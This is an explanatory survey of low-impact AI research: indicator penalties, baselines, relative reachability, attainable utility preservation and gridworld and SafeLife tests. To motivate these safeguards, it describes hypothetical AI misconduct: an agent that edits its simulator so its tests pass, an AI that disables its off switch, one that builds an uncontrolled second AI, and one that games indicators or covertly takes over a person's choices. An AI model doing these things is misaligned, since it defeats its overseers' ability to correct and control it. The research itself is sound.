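# Holding observable world indicators fixed as a side-effect constraint on powerful AI

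## Side effects, baselines and indicators

Low-impact AI is a set of proposals for making a powerful AI safe by limiting how much it changes the world, without first teaching it everything that people value. One proposal uses indicators, which are measurable variables that describe some part of the world, such as a country's GDP, the air pressure over a city or the number of people who die in a year. The designers choose a set of indicators and build the AI to pursue a limited task while the indicators stay close to the values they would have had without the AI. A side effect is any change the AI causes that is not part of its task, and the proposal is meant to prevent harmful side effects.

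### What a task leaves out

An AI can cause this kind of harm without malice or malfunction. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. They argue more generally that an AI scored on one aspect of a large environment may cause major disruption elsewhere to gain even a tiny advantage at its task. Real machines already cause such harm on a small scale. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

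A more capable AI can cause worse side effects because it has more ways to reach the same goal. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam will sort messages. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that a very powerful one could also meet that goal by shutting down the internet. It could likewise meet the goal of curing a patient's cancer by killing the patient and every cell in her body.

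Current AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, show a mild form of the side-effect problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 harmless office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs and made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2%. Among successful runs, the rate of unauthorised changes was 12.8%. Over half of the violations came from ambiguous requests, for example when a model forwarded one of two emails with the same subject instead of asking which one the user meant. On unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark doesn't measure how much damage the changes did, so it is evidence that side effects are common, but not that they are serious.

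### Why a list of forbidden harms falls short

Penalising a robot for breaking vases works if somebody thought of the vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify every disruption in advance, since the same robot might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. The list keeps growing for a powerful AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note that after a clause against killing people, the designers need one against imprisoning them, and then one against making them less happy or less free. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls the explicit listing of safety constraints labour-intensive and brittle. The difficulty is related to the older frame problem in classical AI, the problem of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

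Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the point mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who has seen either trick can rule it out, but there are too many possible tricks to check them all beforehand.

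Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a score must contain for a highly capable AI to maximise it without catastrophe. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the AI needs in reserve in case any particular one is unattainable. For the grid, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is surely too pessimistic. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for clusters of similar outcomes, and they argue that the bound would remain very large.

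A rule against change in general looks more promising than a list because the world already suits people fairly well. Amodei and colleagues expect a random change to be bad far more often than good. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the part of the score that nobody knows how to write. Such a rule takes its information from the current state of the world. The theorem does not directly cover it, because the theorem concerns scores whose content, once the designer's preferences are given, does not depend on how the environment works.

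### The penalty and the hard constraint

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form of a low-impact AI's score as

U = u − μR

The task score is u, R is the penalty for changing the world, and μ is the weight given to that penalty. The rule used to calculate R is called an impact measure. The proposal requires u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, but puts no limit on R. Without the cap on u, the AI could always accept a huge penalty in exchange for a still larger gain at its task.

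Suppose that the task score u runs from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing gives 0 for both u and the impact R. Any plan with R above 1/μ then ranks below doing nothing, however well it performs the task. If μ is 10, this limit is 0.1. Below the limit, the AI accepts another 0.01 of impact whenever that raises the task score by more than 0.1.

A hard constraint does not let the AI trade side effects for reward. It forbids every plan whose impact exceeds a stated limit and lets the AI choose freely among the rest. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer the penalty because some tasks require irreversible effects. An AI that must never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. Under a penalty of the right weight, it breaks the eggs, because it can't make an omelette otherwise,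 but still walks around the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints over fixed penalties in machine learning generally. A fixed penalty lets a system trade a requirement for performance, and anyone can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning. Sometimes no weight gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The constrained solution sits exactly at the limit. With c·sin x as a penalty instead, every weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, where cos x is largest. At c = 1, only these two extremes are optimal. Armstrong and Levinstein fear a similar jump in a low-impact AI, which might do nothing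 for a long time as its operators slowly lower μ and then become dangerous.

### A cancer cure and five indicators

Take an AI whose task is to find and release a cure for one kind of cancer in one country. Its designers want five indicators to stay near baseline, the baseline being the state or course of the world with which they compare the actual one:

- yearly deaths in the country
- its GDP
- its electricity use
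- the closing value of its main stock index
- the temperature of a distant planet

The first four would reflect much of what a runaway AI might do, such as killing people, seizing factories or building enormous data centres. The planet's temperature doesn't matter for its own sake, but is included because an AI that spread beyond Earth in search of resources might well disturb it. Armstrong and Levinstein choose similar indicators: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They also warn against variables tied too closely to the AI. Its own electricity consumption is useless as an indicator because turning the AI on changes it, but a whole county's consumption will work if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

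Suppose the country has 1,000,000 deaths a year and a GDP of 100 on the day the AI starts. Without the AI, an ageing population would bring annual deaths to 1,100,000 in year ten, 20,000 of them from this cancer, and GDP would reach 120. The AI releases a complete cure in year three.

A constraint that kept deaths within half a percent of the no-AI figure would allow a deviation of at most 5,500 deaths, so it would rule out the cure, which would save 20,000 lives. A penalty with a low enough weight would allow the cure. But if the penalty depends only on the size of the deviation, it is the same for saving 20,000 lives as for killing 20,000 people.

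### Three baselines

Naiff and Goel observe in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that judging impact requires a default world to compare against, a way to measure the difference and a model that predicts an action's effects. Researchers have mostly used three default worlds, which give different targets for the same indicator.

| Baseline | What counts as "no change" | Deaths in year ten | GDP in year ten |
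|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it stood when the AI began | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Inaction | The world had the AI never acted | 1,100,000 | 120 |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI now did nothing for one step | 1,080,000 | 120, adjusted for the effects of the cure |

The starting state is the simplest baseline and the worst. Amodei and colleagues warn that an AI penalized for every departure from it will resist all change, including change caused by nature or other people. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated toy restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an AI with this baseline takes the dish off the belt.

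Under the inaction baseline, the AI can let the customer eat, because he would have eaten anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein define this baseline as the world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world well defined, they propose sending the switch-on signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Signal failure is then a real but unlikely event, and the AI can compare the future in which the signal fails with the future in which it gets through. Krakovna and colleagues instead use the world in which the AI is on but takes no action at any step. The two baselines can differ slightly, since people may react to the mere presence of an idle machine. With either one, actual deaths differ from the baseline by 20,000 once the cure is out, which gives the AI a motive for offsetting, meaning an extra action that cancels the change.

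Stepwise inaction removes that motive. It compares each action with doing nothing from the current state of the world, which already includes the cure, so the AI is penalized for the cure only once, in the step that releases it. The penalty does have to account for delayed effects. When an AI sets a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project the world forward with the AI idle, once from the state after the action and once from the state after inaction, and compare what happens. A different weakness remains, which is that doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues note that if the AI is driving a car on a motorway, one step of inaction may end in a crash, and the baseline then contains the accident it should help to prevent.

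### Holding a value still and holding it to its course

Armstrong and Levinstein propose holding each indicator to the course it would have followed without the AI, whether that course rises, falls or fluctuates. For something like a stock index, the course is a range of likely values and not a single number. Holding indicators at today's values would instead oblige the AI in the example to prevent ten years of economic growth. It would also have to prevent another 80,000 deaths a year beyond those prevented by the cure, which sounds welcome but would take a great deal of control over people's lives. It would even have to stop the planet's temperature from varying with its seasons.

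Anyone can look up this year's GDP, but nobody can measure what it would be without the AI. In this scheme, the AI estimates that figure itself, using its own model of the world. How well the AI is restrained therefore depends on how accurate its estimate is.

Distance from the baseline is not the same as harm, either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also compares the world with one in which nobody deploys the AI, but it compares how good the two are by human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase can leave the world worse than it would be without the AI, but this isn't a catastrophe, so the paper adds a scale for how much worse the outcome is. Indicators are at best a proxy for this kind of value, meaning a measured quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being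 a good measure once someone makes it a target.

### Where the views part

Defenders of indicators argue that if there are enough of them, and they are diverse enough, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. They use coarse-graining, which treats all possible worlds with the same indicator values as one. Others would protect options instead. Relative reachability counts how many states of the world have become harder to reach than under the baseline, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in how well the AI could achieve a set of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP. Critics of indicators object that the surest way to keep an indicator fixed is to control everything that affects it, so the rule would push a capable AI towards taking over.

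Four questions are in dispute. How many indicators would it take to constrain an AI that plans better than the people who chose them? Could the AI game the readings, or could the readings gradually stop tracking what they used to track? Could any set of measured variables stand in for welfare, meaning how well people's lives go? Could an AI under this constraint still release a cure for a disease?

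## The case for holding a great many indicators near baseline

Stuart Armstrong, who developed the proposal at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started in 2012 from the idea that anyone facing a superintelligent AI needs to know its goal above all else, because the goal will largely determine what the world looks like afterwards. If an AI changes very little, its goal hardly matters. Armstrong wanted to require that an AI be designed so that the future would look much the same whether or not anybody switched it on. Building such an AI would not settle what goals a powerful AI should have, but it would give people time to correct errors and improve security.

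### From one proxy to a long list

The idea began with a proxy measure of human survival, mentioned in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong then replaced this single proxy with a very long list of measurements. They include each country's GDP, how much sewage flows through each city, what travelling circuses charge for tickets, how much pesticide farmers spray on strawberries and how many captioned cat pictures people look at each minute. The penalty depends on how far the AI changes the probability of each group of worlds with similar readings.

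The list of indicators is odd because it has to be varied. An AI that took over a country's factories could perhaps keep GDP steady, but to stay within the constraint it would also have to keep people flushing toilets, going to the circus and spraying strawberries at their usual rates.

Armstrong did not think the method was foolproof. An AI might take over the cosmos while hardly changing GDP or, more plausibly, interfere with whatever reports GDP to it. But he argued that the AI would have little incentive to do so. Suppose its task score rises with each paperclip up to 1,000 and then stops. Taking over the world would add almost nothing to that score, only a little more certainty that the 1,000 paperclips exist, and each extra indicator is one more thing that could go wrong with the plan.

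Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) works through a smaller case, in which the AI's task is to get one paperclip made inside a sealed box. The task score is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 otherwise. If the AI does nothing, its score and penalty are both 0. If it makes a paperclip or two, its score is close to 1 and its penalty is close to 0. If it takes over the universe to be sure of its paperclip, its score is slightly closer to 1, but the penalty, if it works, is far larger than that gain.

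A bomb destroys the box after an hour, and a cloud of chaotic gas around it should scramble any trace of the paperclip. An AI that was better at prediction than its designers expected might still foresee some faint effect. Its penalty for making the paperclip would then go up, and doing nothing would become more attractive. Underestimating the AI's skill at prediction would therefore leave the designers without a paperclip but would not endanger the planet. However, an unexpectedly inventive AI might find ways to raise its score that hardly change its forecast of the future, and these could be harmful.

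In the discussion of another of his 2013 posts, *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong compares limiting an AI's impact with building an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. The latter would require a way to extract people's preferences, combine them and work out how they would develop, and he thought nobody had one even in principle. Limiting impact is also hard, because the AI must understand physics and correctly locate itself and a few events in the world, but most of this is not a moral problem.

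### Building the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein turn the list into a formula, starting with the wire that may fail to switch the AI on. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it fails. The probability of a future given ¬X does not depend on how probable ¬X is, so the wire can be almost perfectly reliable. The designers then nearly always get to use the AI they built.

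Armstrong and Levinstein would also seal the AI in a box, to hide from everybody outside whether it is running rather than, as is usual, to stop it from acting. People outside would then behave the same way under X and ¬X, so any difference would come from the AI's own decisions. The comparison is still imperfect because, as they admit, people would probably try again if the signal failed.

For any possible world w, the world vector V_w is the list of values that all the indicators take in w. A quantity that varies continuously, such as air pressure, first has to go into bins, for example one bin for every ten pascals. Two worlds belong to the same cell when their world vectors are identical:

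w ≅ v if and only if V_w = V_v

This is the coarse-graining, and the comparison would fail without it. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running there, so every fully described world has probability zero under either X or ¬X. Once worlds share cells, a world with the AI and a world without it can count as the same, provided that all their indicators agree. The penalty is then

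R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

For each cell, the AI takes the probability of ending up there if it is on, subtracts the probability if it is off and ignores the sign. R is the largest of these differences. It is 0 if turning the AI on doesn't change the probability of any cell, and it can't exceed 1.

The formula compares probabilities because anything an AI does will alter the distant future, often in ways it could not have predicted. Nobody has to measure the indicators precisely, since the AI works from its own estimates, and Armstrong and Levinstein accept quite loose definitions of them. But they want a detailed description of the world, and would like millions or billions of indicators. Three hundred yes-or-no indicators already give about 10^90 cells, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

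They picture the result as a region in a space with one dimension for each indicator. The world without the AI is a point inside the region, and the AI may move the world anywhere within it. They hope the whole region is safe, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, so the case depends on the choice of indicators.

### Two indicators and four cells

We can illustrate how the formula ranks plans with two indicators from the cancer case, the country's electricity use and its main stock index. We record only whether each one ends the year inside its forecast range, which gives four cells. A modest plan of running a few laboratories achieves a task score of 0.8. A sweeping plan of seizing enough computing power achieves 1.0, and doing nothing scores 0.

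| Cell | No AI | Modest plan | Sweeping plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in range | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Electricity in range, index out | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Electricity out of range, index in | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Both out of range | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Largest difference from no AI (R) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Task score (u) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Under U = u − μR, the modest plan is worth 0.8 − 0.02μ and the sweeping plan is worth 1.0 − 0.42μ, so the two are equal at μ = 0.5. At μ = 0.1, the AI prefers the sweeping plan by 0.958 to 0.798. At μ = 1, it prefers the modest plan by 0.78 to 0.58. Doing nothing overtakes the modest plan only when μ passes 40. The designers therefore have a wide range of weights, from 0.5 to 40, over which the AI picks the modest plan.

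That range depends on the cap on the task score. If the sweeping plan could score 100, it would beat the modest plan until μ reached 248. Doing nothing would already beat the modest plan at a much lower μ, so no value of μ would make the AI choose the modest plan.

Comparing whole cells also detects changes that checking each indicator separately would miss. Without the AI, electricity use is in range with probability 0.9 and the stock index with probability 0.8. Suppose a third plan gives the four cells probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0 and 0.10. Each indicator is exactly as likely to be in range as before, but electricity use now goes out of range only when the index does too. R is 0.08, four times its value for the modest plan. A new link between indicators that used to be independent is a plausible sign that one agent is influencing both.

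### The largest difference or the sum

With many more than four cells, the maximum can miss a large change. Suppose there are 40 independent indicators, each with four possible ranges, and without the AI each is equally likely to fall in either of its two lowest ranges. About a trillion cells can then occur, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. Now suppose the AI pushes every indicator into its two highest ranges, with either equally likely. Every indicator is certain to end up in a different range, yet no single cell's probability changes by more than one in a trillion.

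Raising μ does not help, because an AI that made one of the 40 indicators certain to fall in its lowest range and left the other 39 alone would have exactly the same R. The maximum works well against an AI that steers the world to one precise outcome, since the probability of that cell jumps towards 1, but it works badly against an AI that changes everything and leaves the details to chance. Adding indicators makes this problem worse.

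The remedy is to add up the differences, as Armstrong does in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, where the penalty covers all possible futures. Half the sum of the differences is called the total variation distance. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of cells, whereas R covers only one cell at a time. In the example with 40 indicators, this distance is 1, the highest possible value. In the four-cell example, the distance is 0.02 for the modest plan and 0.50 for the sweeping plan, and the choice flips at a μ of about 0.42. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, so this change is compatible with their scheme.

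Naiff and Goel restate the proposal using readings instead of probabilities. Their version finds the indicator that deviates most from its baseline value and averages that deviation over the possible outcomes. It would register the change to all 40 indicators. But it needs a common unit for GDP and air pressure, which the version with cells does not. And if the two worlds are independent random draws, their readings will differ by chance, so even doing nothing can be penalized.

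They also describe a related penalty on the change in distance from baseline at each step. If the indicators are 0, 3, 5 and then 1 unit from baseline, the penalties are 3, 2 and −4. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, these add up to 1, the final distance. This penalty suits a robot that has to open a door and close it again, but it seems too lenient for a powerful AI, which could temporarily seize the electricity grid and incur no total penalty if everything returned to normal.

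### The temperature of Venus

The simplest version of the proposal drops probabilities and cells altogether. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, lists a huge number of variables, such as stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars, gives each one a weight and adds up the weighted deviations:

distance = w₁|x₁ − b₁| + w₂|x₂ − b₂| + …

Here x is the actual value of an indicator, b is its baseline value and w is its weight. Armstrong uses this formula to argue that an AI meant to have few harmful side effects and an AI meant to have little impact need very different weights, even if they use the same variables. Researchers often treat these two aims as one. Marklund and colleagues, for example, group Armstrong and Levinstein with the work on relative reachability and AUP because all of it penalises departures from a baseline.

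His example is the average surface temperature of Venus. If an AI cured cancer and Venus became one degree warmer, people would be delighted, so an AI meant to avoid harmful side effects should give Venus a very low weight. For a low-impact AI, the same warming would be a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so massive and so far away. If the AI causes Venus to warm, the attempt to contain it has already failed. The temperature of Venus therefore probably deserves more weight in a low-impact AI than anything on Earth.

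The two weightings can rank plans very differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose μ = 1 and two plans both earn the full task score of 1. One pollutes a river and moves the death rate by 2 units, and the other harms nobody but moves the temperature of Venus by 1 unit. With side-effect weights of 10 for deaths and 0.1 for Venus, the distances are 20 and 0.1, so the AI chooses the plan that warms Venus. With low-impact weights of 1 for deaths and 1,000 for Venus, the distances are 2 and 1,000, and both plans rank below doing nothing.

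The low-impact weights make sense only as an alarm. They would be monstrous as a statement of what matters, since they treat polluting the river as far better than warming Venus. They also make sense only if the AI can always choose to do nothing. Armstrong stresses that a low-impact AI can reach its baseline exactly by staying idle, and he remarks that the measure is really one of no impact.

An AI meant to avoid side effects has no such fallback. Its designers might choose a baseline world without cancer or any terrible side effects, which the AI may be unable to reach. It then has to trade one kind of deviation against another, in ways people might not like or even understand. Armstrong imagines an AI that takes control of everybody's brain. It incurs a small penalty for the metal in people's heads, but can then direct their behaviour to keep all the other variables close to baseline.

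### Detecting power before the AI uses it

Armstrong and Levinstein's list includes the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io for the same reason that Armstrong's includes Venus. Hardly anything an AI might properly do on Earth would affect it, so it should almost never give a false alarm. But an AI could control every country on Earth without affecting Io's rotation, so if the readings came only after the event, the alarm would come late. Air pressure, stock prices and electricity use would change sooner, but they also vary for many innocent reasons, so a list needs both kinds of indicator.

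Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI that already controlled the world could set every indicator to any value. The indicators are meant to catch an AI before it begins any sweeping change. Since R is the AI's own forecast for a plan, the penalty applies while the AI is still choosing a plan. It would have to find one whose entire course, including the early stages of gaining control, left the forecasts almost unchanged.

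Distant indicators also make side effects harder to conceal. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that an AI judged only on the state of the world after 50 years could run amok for 49 and spend the last one restoring everything. Armstrong replied that it would have to catch up with light that left the Earth a year and a half earlier and replace it with images of a false history. He proposed recording the state of the world in finer detail the further one goes from Earth, so that traces escaping into space would count heavily. The commenter answered that an AI assigned to deflect a comet might let it break up into dust that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe. The plan is far-fetched, but it shows that distant indicators help only while events on Earth can still affect them.

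Physics alone can't decide which changes should count as large. Naiff and Goel describe an AI which works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass involved, killing every human being would be a trivial change by comparison. Somebody who cares about people therefore has to choose the indicators. This is a much smaller job than writing down everything that people value, but it still requires value judgements.

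Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines an explicit measure of power that has nearly the same form as R but covers everything the AI might do, rather than one plan. The paper models an AI that can only give advice. The AI's power is the total variation distance between the future without it and the most different future it could bring about. Oberman intends this to count a capacity for destruction as power, and separately defines what the person it advises can still achieve.

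In the same model, the AI can also gain power while leaving behaviour at baseline. It recommends exactly what the person would have done anyway, the person gets used to following its advice, and its influence over later decisions grows. A check on how far each message moves the person does not detect this, however strict the threshold. R offers some protection if the indicators extend far enough into the future, because the AI has to forecast the effects of its whole plan, including any later use of the person's trust. In one of Oberman's examples, the best policy for an AI rewarded for approval builds up reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15.

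The choice of variables matters just as much in Oberman's model. In its simplest example, the person's surroundings never change, so a measure of the surroundings alone would read zero even as the AI took over the person's choices. Oberman's measure detects the takeover because it also records what the person does.

### Measures that need no list of indicators

In 2013, Armstrong thought that a measure based on information was more promising than the list of indicators. The intuition was that an observer should learn less about the future from finding out whether the AI had been switched on than from other evidence. Armstrong and Levinstein develop several measures of this kind alongside the indicators.

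One measure in *Reduced impact AI* treats an AI as low-impact if nobody could later tell that it had been active. The paper introduces the idea with a man whose existence has left no evidence that anyone can find 50 years later. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner examining everything in the world at some later date, perhaps also after 50 years. Because such a reasoner might always find some trace, they ask how much evidence it would need. It sees a random share of the data, which grows until the data are on average ten times as likely if the AI was active as if it was not, or the reverse. A tiny sample is enough to detect an AI that has reorganised the world. As printed, their R is the size of that sample, which is smallest for the most conspicuous AI, so the penalty has to increase as the share falls, for example by being one minus the share.

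A more abstract measure compares only the shapes of the two forecasts. Without a powerful AI, probability should be spread over a great many futures, whereas an AI that optimised the world would concentrate it on a few. Means, variances and peaks could reveal the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a forecast with the right statistics and still put almost all the probability on a world optimised for its own goal.

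The remaining measure asks how important it is to know whether the AI is on. It uses a large set of possible goals, each written as a utility function u′ that scores every world, and a large set of background facts, from which it takes different selections S:

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

E stands for the expected score. The penalty is low only if learning that the AI is on makes little difference to the expected score for any goal, whatever else one already knows. The goals should include more or less everything humans might care about, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could propose them. The designers would add further goals to cover dangers they hadn't thought of, and exclude any that refer directly to whether the AI is on.

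The goals also need a common scale. Multiplying every score for one goal by a thousand doesn't change the preferences it represents, but would make that goal dominate the maximum. Once the scale is fixed, nobody has to decide which goal is right, because the AI has to leave the prospects for all of them nearly unchanged.

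## The case for protecting options instead: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Armstrong and Levinstein's last measure is based on how well the world would turn out under many possible goals. From 2018, other researchers measured something narrower, how much an action changes what the AI itself could still bring about. Breaking a vase counts as a large effect because no later action brings the vase back, and moving a chair counts as a small one because the AI can move it back. The designers don't have to think of vases or chairs beforehand.

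Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the main reason for keeping options open. They assume that designers repeatedly write a goal for an AI, see what it does and then correct the goal. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes some time, but one that breaks the expensive machinery can't do its job even if its owners correct its goal immediately. An AI that preserves its ability to achieve many goals will probably preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even though nobody has written that goal down.

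### Counting the states an AI can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues start from the set of all possible states of the AI's environment. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the AI takes to get from x to y under that policy, and E is the average over chance events. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state 100 steps away has about 0.37, and a state the AI can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter and R is the probability of ever reaching y.

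Earlier methods measured only how hard it would be to return to one state, usually the starting state. That measure hits its maximum after any irreversible action, so an AI that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more at no extra cost. Relative reachability looks at every state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The current state is s, the baseline state is s′, and |S| is the number of states. Each state y contributes its loss in reachability compared with the baseline, or zero if y has become easier to reach.

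Suppose a room holds 100 vases, the AI can break them but not mend them, and γ = 1. Breaking one vase puts half of the possible arrangements out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all 100 brings it to just under 1. Each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it would also bring back some of the value judgements the method was meant to avoid.

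### Measuring how well the AI could achieve other goals

AUP replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which the AI never has to pursue. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for an action as

Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The current state is s, the action under consideration is a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these totals, compared with doing nothing for one step. The AI's score is then

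R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

In this formula, R is the reward for the actual task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Scale is the sum of the totals after doing nothing. If the AI could earn 10, 20 and 20 on three goals after doing nothing, and 10, 5 and 25 after some action, the changes are 0, 15 and 5. The penalty is their sum, 20, divided by the scale, 50, which gives 0.4.

Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP that has one goal for each state and counts only losses. AUP can use far fewer goals, and they can be random. This works only if the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. It often does. For example, a robot that damages its own arm gets worse at almost everything.

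### Why gains in ability count

There are two reasons to penalise an AI for becoming more capable. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an AI should stay out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects, even when such a position would be convenient. Turner and colleagues add a reason involving shutdown. Suppose an AI predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it disables the switch. Once off, it can't achieve any goal, so disabling the switch improves its prospects on all of them. AUP penalises this heavily, while a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalise it at all.

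The comparison has to extend far enough into the future. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on, the discount is 0.996, and the AI has two steps in which it can disable its off switch. If it disables the switch now, the goal is worth 250. If it does nothing now, the goal is still worth 249, because the AI could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, when the real difference is 250. The remedy is to project forward past the moment of shutdown, assuming the AI stays idle, which is the same method used to detect other delayed effects.

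Counting gains also creates a loophole, which Naiff and Goel describe. The penalty covers only what the AI itself can do, so the AI could build a second AI that it does not control and leave the forbidden work to that one. Building a second AI does not get around a measure that penalizes only losses.

### The gridworld tests

Researchers first tested both measures in gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few squares where the AI moves one step at a time. Krakovna and colleagues compared three measures (the older unreachability measure, relative reachability and AUP) under each of the three baselines, with 20 runs for each version. For every version, they tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted. The results therefore show what a penalty can do at a good weight, which a real designer would have to find without the hidden score.

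In the box test, the AI has to push a box out of its way, either aside or into a corner, where it stays for good. The unreachability measure failed under every baseline because both pushes make the exact starting state unreachable and so receive the same penalty. Relative reachability and AUP passed under every baseline.

In the vase test, the AI earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken had the AI done nothing, so under the inaction baseline, several measures led the AI to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoided this because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty for the AI to cancel. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, all the measures passed. In the sushi test, the only failures were relative reachability and AUP with the starting-state baseline.

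Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests with 30 random goals and a λ of 0.67. They used a standard learner with no penalty as the comparison, and also tested three variants of AUP, each with one design choice changed.

| Method | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
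| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

AUP's success on all five tests comes more from its baseline and from counting gains as well as losses than from its use of goals. The version of relative reachability tested here used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains. AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Relative reachability needs the distance between every pair of states, whereas AUP needs one learned estimate per goal, and five random goals were enough in the box test.

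The tests also showed that the AI never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the target square ended the run, and after that the AI could earn nothing on any auxiliary goal. AUP counted this as the loss of every option, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and finishing was worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP in a much larger simulation, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). This test suite is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The AI earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green cells, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the AI.

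Random goals over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so Turner and colleagues used one goal. The AI first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary goal. The AI spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this meaningless goal, then 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this AI with one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard learning method.

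| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
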